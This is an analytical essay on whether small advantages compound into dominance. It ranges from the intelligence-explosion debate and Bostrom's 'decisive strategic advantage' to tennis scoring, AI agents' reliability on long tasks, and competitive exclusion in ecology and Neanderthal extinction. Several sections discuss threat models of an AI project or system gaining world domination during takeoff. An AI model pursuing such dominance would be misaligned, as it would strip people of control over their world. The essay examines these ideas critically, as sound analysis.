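# Whether small advantages compound into decisive influence, from human contests to AI takeoff

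## The argument and the terms it depends on

The argument that small advantages compound appears in economics, evolutionary biology, military strategy and the study of artificial intelligence (AI). In its simplest form, the argument is that a person, firm, state or AI system slightly faster or more capable than its rivals will end up with almost everything, because each gain helps produce the next. Writers on AI use it to predict what a developer, or an AI system itself, could do with a modest head start during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

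If two people each invest $10,000 for retirement, one at 6 per cent a year and the other at 7, their accounts differ by $100 after the first year. After 40 years one holds about $103,000 and the other about $150,000, or 46 per cent more. That is a large difference from a single percentage point, but the larger account is still far from holding almost all of the combined money. It would take some 490 years to reach a hundred times the size of the other, with no deposits to or withdrawals from either. Whether a small advantage becomes decisive therefore depends largely on how it grows, for how long, and what "decisive" means.

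### Naam's argument and Branwen's reply

The most explicit exchange on the matter began in 2014, when the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote two guest posts for science-fiction writer Charlie Stross's blog. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, called both posts excellent and offered a slight rebuttal. Naam argued against the idea of an AI that very quickly redesigns itself into something vastly more intelligent, a scenario that Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2008 under the name "foom". In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, he agreed that machines could in principle outthink people, but said the task was tremendously harder than its most enthusiastic proponents believed.

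His reasoning starts from how a problem's difficulty grows with its size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. If each extra city doubles the work of finding an exact answer, a computer a thousand times faster than its rival can handle only about ten more cities in the same time, since ten doublings make 1,024. Being much faster therefore improves the results only slightly. Naam's own example was computational chemistry, which remains hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s.

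He then supposed that designing intelligence is a problem of this kind. Let an entity of intelligence 1 be able to build one of intelligence 2, and let difficulty rise with the square of the intelligence sought, so that the first step has a difficulty of 4. The new entity has twice the research ability and can manage a difficulty of 8, which yields a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83. The generations after that reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series closes in on 4 without ever passing it. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, each generation would double the last and growth would never stop. (Naam's first post had a starker figure, that an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only one 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. On the rule just given the successor comes out 41 per cent more intelligent.)

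Others have reached similar conclusions by other routes. CITP, Princeton University's technology-policy centre, published a continuous-time version in which intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. In this model, intelligence grows like T log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* condenses a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad relies on measurements by Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

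Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, answered Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that readers were discussing by July 2016. Gwern first restated the argument step by step. Most tasks that matter are computationally hard. Hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes, so the best agent solves problems only slightly larger than its rivals can. Slightly larger problems earn slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term consequences. The conclusion is that even very intelligent machines will change little.

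Branwen disputes every step of the argument. Exact solutions may be infeasible, but good approximations are often possible. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Naam also held computing power fixed, whereas a capable agent could acquire more of it. And a series that levels off can do so well above the human starting point, as the one that approaches 4 does. These replies concern AI and algorithms, but two others deny premises that apply to any contest between unequal rivals.

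One of the denied premises is that small gains on a task bring small rewards. An athlete who wins a race by a fraction of a second takes the whole title. A haulage company that trims the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes raises its profit by far more than that, because its profit is only a few per cent of revenue. If it keeps $3 of every $100 it takes in, saving one more dollar raises its profit by a third.

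The other is that small rewards stay small in the long run. Against this, Branwen points to compound interest, and to outcomes that are the product of many factors, such as a scientist's motivation, intelligence and creativity. Someone 10 per cent better on each of seven such factors produces almost twice as much (1.1 to the seventh power is 1.95). Repetition has a similar effect. A chess engine with a good chance of winning one game has a far better chance of winning a match.

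Branwen is right that neither premise holds in general, and one clear counterexample is enough to show it. But the examples differ in how much winning helps the winner afterward. The sprinter gets the whole prize but starts the next race no faster than before. The haulier's extra profit could pay for better software and so for further savings, though its rivals can buy software too. Branwen's comparison of animal brains is weaker support than it looks, because the human advantage is not small. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Their dominance of the planet is evidence that diminishing returns can coexist with enormous consequences, since each added neuron presumably brought less than the one before. Branwen draws the modest conclusion that anyone who wants to set limits on AI must trace the path from computing power to performance on tasks, then to control of resources,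 and then to economic or military results. Anyone who predicts dominance must trace the same path.

Naam later turned from theory to measurement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). The essay accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports contrary evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in progress at the developer Anthropic.

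### Bostrom's question about the front-runner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". An agent with such an advantage could choose to establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

In his account, whether the leading AI project would get that far depends on how its lead over the next project compares with the duration of the takeoff. Suppose the lead is six months. If takeoff lasts a week, the first project finishes before the second begins, and its system is the only superintelligent one in the world. If takeoff lasts five years, the second project begins when the first is a tenth of the way through, and the two develop side by side for most of that time. In *Evaluating Decisive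 Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale expects systems built on today's large language models to need months or years to become strongly superintelligent, and therefore considers a decisive advantage less likely.

The comparison is a useful first test, but a project that fails it can still be far ahead. If capability grew tenfold each year during the five-year takeoff, a project six months ahead would be about 3.2 times as capable as its rival throughout. Whether that lead is narrow or wide depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability.

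### Ratio, gap and lag

One can measure a lead as a ratio (the leader has 1.1 times as much), a gap (the leader has 10 units more), or a lag (the follower is now where the leader was two years ago). All three measures show the same leader, but they often give different results for whether the lead is growing. In the cases below, the leader starts with 110 units and the follower with 100.

| What happens | Ratio | Gap | Lag |
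|---|---|---|---|
| Both add 10 units a year for 50 years | falls from 1.10 to 1.02 | stays at 10 | stays at 1 year |
| Both grow 5 per cent a year for 50 years | stays at 1.10 | rises from 10 to 115 | stays at about 2 years |
| Both speed up from 5 to 50 per cent a year, and 10 years pass | stays at 1.10 | rises from 10 to 577 | falls from about 2 years to 12 weeks |

The absolute gap can widen even while the follower catches up in relative terms. If a country with an income of 1,000 grows 5 per cent a year and a poorer one with an income of 100 grows 7 per cent, their incomes after 50 years will be about 11,500 and 2,900. The ratio between them will have fallen from 10 to under 4, but the gap will be more than nine times as wide.

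For rivals that grow at the same steady rate, the lag in years equals the logarithm of the ratio between them divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The same lag therefore corresponds to a larger ratio when growth is faster. Kokotajlo (2019) builds on this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He imagines a leading AI project whose lead over the second falls from a year to six months while progress accelerates. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, so the lead becomes shorter in time but larger in progress. However, he assumes elsewhere that AI progress will run 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, which would make six months equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. Getting 15 to 150 years requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. This threefold difference matters a good deal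 because he takes a lead of about 30 industrial-era years to be enough for world conquest.

Compounding widens the ratio between two rivals only if the leader grows at a higher percentage rate than the follower. If they grow at the same rate, the ratio stays constant, however fast that rate is. If the leader grows at rate g and the follower at rate h, the ratio after t years is the starting ratio multiplied by ((1 + g)/(1 + h)) to the power t. Suppose two rivals start level and grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year. After 100 years the ratio is about 2.7, which might not be decisive. After 1,000 years it is about 17,000. The difference in rates therefore has to last, and in most human affairs a century is already a long time for one party to keep growing faster than another. If both rates are ten times higher, at 30 and 20 per cent a year, the ratio reaches 2.7 in a little over 12 years.

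Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, asked why anyone should expect intelligence to behave differently from money. People can invest money to get more, usually with steady exponential growth. One participant replied that using intelligence to improve one's own mind would be a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth, which looks steady to those inside it, would look explosive to a premodern society. Another observed that people spend more as they grow richer, which slows the compounding. The first reply implies that an AI system could raise its own growth rate, and the second that its growth would slow less because it would consume less of its gains.

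### Winning, owning and ruling

People who say that a small edge becomes decisive may mean any of three outcomes: an agent wins a given contest almost every time, it comes to hold most of the resources, or it can impose its will on everyone else. Bostrom's term describes the third. Proponents often slide from one outcome to another. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner goes from leading on superintelligence to a decisive military advantage, and within a few lines to "complete dominance" over those who lack it. He may be right, but each step needs its own support.

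A chess engine that beats every human player gains no resources by winning. Victories turn into resources only if the winner can keep the prize and use it in the next contest.

Even an enormous gain in productivity may leave a team with less than half of the world's resources. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. He noted that if it became 10,000 times as productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of total output. That would be ten trillion dollars a year, about an eighth of what the world produced at the time. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's militaries.

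Wealth also does not automatically bring control. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by governments than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world if it can gain control of one crucial part of it, such as the major powers' armed forces. On that view, an agent could rule without first owning very much. Christiano doubted that AI would have such an advantage in theft or war unless its abilities jumped suddenly and took the world by surprise.

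The ability to dominate also differs from the willingness to do it. Bostrom kept the two separate, but pimpale argues that a power its holder would never use hardly counts, and so requires both the ability and a plausible political will to stop all rivals from developing stronger technology. The distinction mattered after 1945, when the United States led in atomic weapons. Several senior officers favoured a preventive war while the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with atomic weapons, but the government declined to start one. Members of the reading group disagreed on whether the United States could have won. Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world that way, but noted that it was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group within the atomic weapons project would have found it hard to do the same.

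## How repetition turns a small edge into near-certain victory

An agent with a small edge in each round can win a contest almost every time without growing stronger, if the contest has many rounds. The edge adds up over the rounds, while the luck partly cancels out. Tennis is a good example because its scoring has several layers, each of which repeats the one below it.

### From points to matches

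To win a game, a player needs at least four points and a lead of two. Six games with a lead of two make a set (at six games all, a tie-break usually settles it), and the match goes to the first player to win two sets or, in the longer format, three. Suppose one player wins every point with probability p, whatever has happened before, and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. That player's chance of winning a game is

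p⁴(1 + 4q + 10q²) + 20p³q³ × p²/(p² + q²).

The first part covers games won before the opponent has three points. The second covers games that reach three points each, known as deuce. From deuce, a player who wins two points in a row wins the game, and if the players win one each, the score returns to deuce. The chance of winning from deuce is therefore p²/(p² + q²). *Game, Set, Match* (2026) gives the same formula. With p at 0.55, the two parts are 0.44 and 0.18, so the player wins 62 per cent of games. The same method gives the chance of winning a set, and then a match.

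| Points won | Games won | Sets won | Best-of-three matches won | Best-of-five matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 63% |
| 53% | 57% | 70% | 79% | 84% |
| 54% | 60% | 76% | 86% | 91% |
| 55% | 62% | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| 58% | 69% | 92% | 98% | over 99% |

A player who wins 55 points for every 45 lost therefore wins about 20 long matches for every one lost.

In *Roger Federer Holds Court at Dartmouth Commencement* (2024), the tennis champion Roger Federer said that he won almost 80 per cent of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54 per cent of the points in them. That is a large amplification, though smaller than the table predicts. One likely reason is that his 54 per cent is an average over strong and weak opponents. A player who won 58 per cent of points against half the field and 50 per cent against the rest would also average about 54, but would win only 74 per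 cent of best-of-three matches, because many of the extra points against the weaker half would come in matches the player was already almost certain to win.

Points also differ in importance. *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (2026) separates ordinary points from crucial ones, which can end a game, a set or the match. On that definition, a player who won half the ordinary points but 55 per cent of the crucial ones would win about 54 per cent of games. This advantage over an even split is roughly a third of what the player would gain by winning 55 per cent of all points.

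Using a single value of p simplifies the game in other ways. Servers win more points than receivers, so *Making Tennis Fairer* (2025) gives each player a separate probability of winning a point on serve. Points are also not quite independent, since a player who has just won one is slightly more likely to win the next. This effect is small enough that the simple calculation is still a good approximation.

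### How many rounds an edge needs

In the standard chess rating system, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten.

Gwern Branwen applied the formula to Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of about 2882, and Komodo, a leading chess engine of 2016 with a rating of 3358. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. Branwen took this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game and calculated that Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The gap is approximate, because engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

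An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. Komodo would also score 0.94 if it won 88 per cent of its games and drew the rest, and it would then never lose a match. Ignoring draws hardly matters when the gap is this large, but it can matter a great deal between near-equals. A player with an expected score of 0.55 might win 10 per cent of games and draw the other 90. That player would win 41 per cent of five-game matches and draw 59 per cent, whereas a calculation that ignored draws would give 59 per cent wins and 41 per cent losses.

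Over n rounds, the stronger side's expected margin grows in proportion to n, but the typical effect of luck grows only in proportion to the square root of n. If the stronger side wins each round with probability p, then after about 1/(p − ½)² rounds its expected margin is twice the typical effect of luck (two standard deviations), and it comes out ahead about 98 times in 100. Halving the edge quadruples the number of rounds needed. A side with a 60 per cent chance of winning each round needs about 100 rounds, a side with 55 per cent needs about 400, and a side with 51 per cent needs about 10,000.

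In the gambler's ruin problem, two players start with n units each and bet one unit a round until one of them has nothing left. A player who wins each round with probability p ruins the other with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)ⁿ), where q = 1 − p. A player who wins 51 per cent of rounds therefore wins the whole contest 60 per cent of the time when each side starts with 10 units, and 98 per cent of the time when each starts with 100. Larger reserves help the stronger player because they prolong the contest, from about 100 rounds on average to about 4,800. If both players bet everything on the first round, the stronger one wins 51 per cent of the time, however much they started with.

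Unequal reserves can outweigh the edge. A player who holds i of the N units in play wins with probability (1 − (q/p)^i)/(1 − (q/p)^N). With 10 units against 100, the 51 per cent player wins only a third of the time. Without the edge, the same player would win 9 per cent of the time.

### Chains in which every step must succeed

A man must win seven best-of-five matches in a row to win a Grand Slam tennis tournament. If he has a 95 per cent chance of winning each match, his chance of winning the title is only about 70 per cent. The many points within a match favour him, but because a single loss puts him out, each additional match he must play lowers his chance of the title.

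Many tasks have this second form. If an agent completes each step with probability p, one failure ruins the whole task, and failures are independent, then it completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. Its chance of success falls to half at ln 0.5/ln p steps, which is 69 steps if it completes each step 99 per cent of the time, 138 at 99.5 per cent, and 693 at 99.9 per cent. On a 693-step task, the 99.9 per cent agent succeeds half the time and the 99 per cent agent about once in a thousand attempts.

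The edge in these cases is small only when measured as a difference in success rates. An agent that improves from 99 to 99.5 per cent halves its error rate, which doubles the length of the chain it can complete. Improving from 50 to 55 per cent only lengthens the chain from 1 step to about 1.2. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that AI progress can look slower than it is. For the chain to keep doubling, accuracy has to rise from 99 to 99.5 per cent, then to about 99.75 and 99.87. Each gain is half the one before, so progress appears to slow on tests of short tasks.

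Their experiment separated the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to make one. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of still being correct by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, a model's chance would not have dropped below 50 per cent until turn 69, so accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

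Sinha and colleagues found one cause by planting wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better, but not the errors in it. The errors had no such effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Their per-step accuracies would be 99.99 and 99.81 per cent, less than 0.2 percentage points apart, yet GPT-5's chain is 18 times as long. Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than real work, though, and Sinha and colleagues note that their measure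 of complete tasks doesn't account for models correcting their own mistakes, which many real tasks would allow.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures task length in human working time instead of steps. It timed software engineers on a set of tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and defined a system's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. It did not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, which ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

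Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human, much as radioactive atoms decay. An agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work would then have a one in four chance of finishing two days' work. The length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time should be about 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon, the length it completes half the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Under Ord's proposal, the length for 99 per cent reliability is about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, and each additional nine of reliability divides it by roughly ten.

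People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20 per cent of those that took 12 hours, compared with a predicted figure of about 6 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the average might mix people of different ability.

Ord later concluded that AI systems do not have a constant failure rate either. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis in which the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the overall scale and k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is lower, failures become rarer as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, a system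 that completes half its one-day tasks would complete 35 per cent of its two-day tasks, rather than the 25 per cent implied by a constant rate. But its 99 per cent horizon would be less than a thousandth of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and puts the 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as high.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objected that such curves cannot show how failure rates change within a task. Suppose a system completes 90 per cent of easy one-hour tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, and its failure rate on each kind is constant over time. With equal numbers of both, it completes 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 41 per cent of two-hour tasks. The overall failure rate seems to decline only because most attempts that survive the first hour are on easy tasks.

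Zhao therefore turned to repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a comparable two-hour task. The two successes are less likely than the one if failures become rarer during the task, and more likely if failures become more frequent. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any AI system in METR's data. For the five leading systems in METR's earlier data release, the results suggested a rising rate. In the later release, the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on. Even if the rate does rise, that may mean only that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people.

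The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The formula for chains of steps is still a useful baseline, but METR's data do not yet support precise predictions of how long a system can work at 99 per cent reliability.

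### When repetition does not help

These calculations apply only to contests with repeated rounds, but many important contests happen once. A state with a 55 per cent chance of winning a single decisive battle still has a 45 per cent chance of losing it.

Rounds also need to be at least partly independent. A tennis player might win 65 per cent of points on good days and 45 per cent on bad ones, with equal numbers of each, for an average of about 55 per cent. The player would win nearly every match on good days but few on bad ones, or about 54 per cent of best-of-three matches overall. In best-of-five matches, the figure would fall to 52 per cent, because playing more points on a bad day makes defeat more likely.

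Repeated runs of an AI system have a similar weakness, because they tend to succeed or fail together. In METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this would have happened in about 60 per cent of sets if the runs had been independent. A user who runs the same system ten times on a task therefore gets much less than ten independent chances. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote among parallel attempts lengthened the chains only slightly.

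Sometimes luck affects results so much that a small edge can't make victory near-certain in any realistic number of rounds. Branwen observed that an investing edge of 1 per cent a year is worth a fortune. But suppose an investor beats the market by 1 percentage point a year on average, and results typically vary by 10 points from year to year. The investor's chance of being ahead of the market is about 74 per cent after 40 years, and it takes 400 years to reach 98 per cent.

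Opponents may also learn to counter an advantage. *Nash at Wimbledon* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2016) analysed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 professional tennis matches. Game theory predicts that a server will mix serves to the left and right so that both win equally often. If one worked better, the server would use it more and the receiver would prepare for it, until the difference was gone. Men's results matched the theory very closely and women's somewhat less so. A better serve still wins more points overall, but the server cannot keep gaining by favouring one direction.

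Adaptation can also change a whole career. Early in Federer's career, an opponent said publicly that Federer would be the favourite for the first two hours, but that the opponent would be the favourite after that. Federer responded by training much harder. A forecast that the opponent would keep his advantage in long matches for the next decade would have been badly wrong.

A player can be almost certain to win overall and still take only slightly more than half the rewards. If two rivals play 10,000 rounds for a dollar a round, and one wins 51 per cent of them on average, that player is about 98 per cent certain to finish with more money, but the expected split is $5,100 to $4,900. If the whole $10,000 instead goes to whoever wins more rounds, the same player has about a 98 per cent chance of taking it all. Playing a million rounds for the same prize would raise that player's expected winnings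 only slightly.

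## How a slightly faster growth rate displaces rivals

In evolution, organisms that do slightly better leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the advantage. The gains therefore compound, unlike in tennis, where winning a point does not make a player better at winning the next one. Eventually the population runs out of food or space, and from then on one type can increase only if another declines.

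### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a population has two types, and the faster one leaves 1.02 offspring for every one the slower leaves. The ratio of the faster type to the slower then grows by 2 per cent each generation. This ratio is 1 to 99 when the faster type makes up 1 per cent of the population, and 99 to 1, or 9,801 times higher, when it makes up 99 per cent. Growing from 1 to 99 per cent therefore takes ln 9,801/ln 1.02, or about 460 generations.

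The faster type starts at one in a hundred, and its share is 7 per cent after 100 generations, 35 after 200, 79 after 300 and 97 after 400. The takeover seems to speed up and then slow down, but the odds, meaning the ratio of the faster type to its rival, grow at the same rate throughout. Halving the advantage roughly doubles the time. Starting at one in a million instead of one in a hundred also only about doubles it.

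Bacteria that divide every half hour go through 460 generations in less than ten days. People, at 25 years a generation, take about 11,500 years, so for them an advantage of 2 per cent a generation is only 0.08 per cent a year.

### How chance removes most advantages

This calculation assumes that each type reproduces at exactly its average rate, which is reasonable for large populations but not for a single individual. If the number of surviving offspring varies at random around an average of 1.02 (a Poisson distribution), about 36 per cent of carriers leave none. Many other lines die out within a few generations.

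A carrier's line dies out only if every child's line does. If π is the chance that one carrier's line survives indefinitely, this condition gives 1 − π = e^(−1.02π), so π is about 0.039. In the 1920s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane derived the general rule that, for a small advantage in a large population, the chance of survival is about twice the advantage. A mutation that gives a 2 per cent advantage therefore fails about 96 times in 100, and has to arise some 25 times on average before it takes hold. The chance that at least one line survives is 33 per cent with 10 carriers alive at once and 98 per cent with 100.

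In a small population, chance can decide the outcome even later. The geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated that a single carrier with advantage s takes over a population of N with a probability of about (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)). With no advantage, the probability is 1/N, and an advantage much smaller than 1/N hardly changes it. An advantage of 0.1 per cent raises the probability from 1 to only 1.1 per cent in a population of 100, but from one in a million to one in 500 in a population of a million.

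### Hardin's savings bank

The ecologist Garrett Hardin turned the arithmetic into a general law in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960): "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two species that do not interbreed live in the same place in exactly the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely.

Hardin explained this with an imaginary savings bank that pays one of its two depositors 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes away $1 million, split between them in proportion to their savings. Eventually, the depositor with the higher rate has all the money. The bank's limit represents the finite food and shelter in any environment, and Hardin attributed the extinction of the slower-growing species to a "compound-interest effect".

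The bank's withdrawals leave the ratio between the two accounts unchanged, but they cap the total. Without that cap, the slower saver would still grow richer every year despite holding a falling share. Because the total is capped, the slower saver's balance eventually falls to nothing. The same difference in growth rates can therefore be harmless in an expanding economy but eliminate the slower-growing population in a full habitat.

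Displacement can also take a very long time. If the depositors start with equal sums, the faster one needs about 47,000 years to hold 99 per cent of the money, and some 190,000 years to reduce the other to a penny. Hardin was thinking of geological time. But chance also matters over such periods, and a difference of about 0.01 per cent would have little effect in a population of a few thousand.

Hardin added an "axiom of inequality", that no two real processes run at precisely equal rates, so one competitor must always be faster. The axiom makes the principle difficult to test, because when two species coexist, its supporters conclude that their ways of life must differ in some unnoticed way. Hardin accepted this difficulty and compared the principle to Newton's first law, which no one can test in isolation because some force acts on every body. He considered the principle useful because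 it prompts ecologists to look for the difference.

One experiment he described came close to the ideal conditions. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions either could win, so a species' victory does not by itself prove that it had the advantage.

### What protects the slower rival

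A lake or a patch of ocean can contain dozens of species of phytoplankton, the microscopic plants and algae that drift in open water. These species need much the same nutrients, which are scarce in summer, and turbulence mixes the water so well that they have little chance to live apart. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked why one species had not displaced all the rest.

Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions change before any species can displace the others. If one alga grows 2 per cent faster than another and both reproduce daily, it needs about 460 days to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, and the season changes well before that. He expected complete exclusion among laboratory animals in constant conditions, and perhaps among bacteria that breed very fast. Birds and mammals live long enough to experience many changes of season, so the winner has to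 be the species that copes best with the whole range of conditions.

However, a changing environment doesn't always keep the slower rival from being displaced. If one type grows 2 per cent faster for 100 generations and the other grows 2 per cent faster for the next 100, the ratio between them returns to where it started. If the second type's advantage is only 1 per cent, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of about 2.7 each cycle, and the first needs roughly four times as long to take over as it would under constant conditions. Reversals prevent exclusion only if they balance, and an exact balance is unlikely to last. Hutchinson saw a related difficulty. If the weather kept reshuffling the competitors, chance should eventually eliminate some of them, yet sediments from one pond showed that the same few kinds of algae had lived there together for long periods.

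Rivals are protected more durably when the leader's advantage shrinks as the leader becomes more common. Some algae, for example, need vitamins that other species produce in excess. Such an alga may be more efficient than the producers, but it loses its supply if it crowds them out. If its advantage is 3 per cent when it is rare and falls steadily to zero at 75 per cent of the population, it will rise to that share and stay there. A predator can have a similar effect if it holds down one competitor and leaves the other alone. Hutchinson doubted that these relationships could explain how dozens of species coexist, but they can certainly keep two or three together.

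Species can also divide up the resources. Three species of ground finch share a habitat on the same Galápagos islands, and the larger ones tend to eat larger seeds. The ornithologist David Lack at first considered this difference incidental, but he later reasoned from the exclusion principle that something must be keeping the species from competing fully. Hardin saw the same strategy among firms that sell slightly different products to avoid direct competition. He also pointed out that people, unlike finches, can foresee exclusion and act to prevent it, by forming cartels or passing laws against monopoly.

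### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Eurasia for some 300,000 years, then disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' main expansion into Europe. The two populations lived in similar ways and wanted similar land, so the Neanderthals' disappearance looks like competitive exclusion. To go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population through selection alone, modern humans would have needed an advantage of about 4.7 per cent a generation if the change took 5,000 years, or 1.9 per cent if it took 12,000.

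Flores's *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* gives a smaller figure. Both populations have the same birth rate, which declines as they fill the territory, but modern humans have a slightly lower death rate. The ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans therefore shrinks exponentially. Flores estimated that a difference in mortality of 0.3 to 0.8 per cent would fit an extinction lasting 5,000 to 10,000 years. But the formula used gives only the time for the ratio to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value, which is far from extinction. For Neanderthals to go from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in that time, the difference would have to be about nine times larger, roughly 3 to 7 per cent.

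Even smaller changes can wipe out a population whose births barely balance its deaths. Degioanni and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, calculated that a fall of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest children would have driven the Neanderthals extinct in under 2,000 years. A fall of 0.4 per cent would have done so in 10,000 years. These figures describe the Neanderthals' own survival rates, whatever lowered them, and do not measure how much better modern humans did.

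A rival explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance requires no such difference. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) simulated hunter-gatherer bands in two regions, one covering Africa and the other Europe and the Levant. At each step, one band died out at random and was replaced by a copy of another band from the same region, regardless of species. Occasionally, a band from Africa joined those in Europe. No band had an advantage, yet the Neanderthals always disappeared in the simulations, because they could not return once their last band died out, while new bands of modern humans kept arriving even if earlier ones had failed.

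The researchers then allowed migration in both directions. The larger population was still likely to win, with odds close to the square of the ratio of the population sizes. If Africa had twice as many bands as Europe, modern humans were about four times as likely as Neanderthals to end up with both regions.

Chance could also have worked quickly enough. Kolodny and Feldman assumed 12,000 years of coexistence and a European population of 5,000 people in bands of 50. Under those assumptions, chance alone would have been too slow only if a band's territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. They added that chance would have outweighed any overall advantage of 0.01 per cent or less, and perhaps advantages of up to 1 per cent where only a few hundred or a few thousand people were in contact. An advantage well below 1 per cent could not have completed the replacement by itself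 in 5,000 to 12,000 years, and it might not have affected the outcome. The Neanderthal case is therefore weak evidence for the power of very small advantages.

The neutral model gives modern humans a different advantage, a larger population that keeps sending out migrants. Researchers at the University of Cambridge concluded that modern humans arrived with more than ten times the Neanderthals' numbers. Better tools or a wider diet might have produced that larger population, in which case those advantages still mattered, but earlier and on another continent.

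Migration can also replace a population without extra deaths. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) found that repeated small-scale immigration and interbreeding could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. As a rough illustration, if newcomers supplied 1 per cent of each generation's genes, the original share would fall to 1 per cent in about 460 generations. A group with a 2 per cent growth advantage would take about as long to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of a population.

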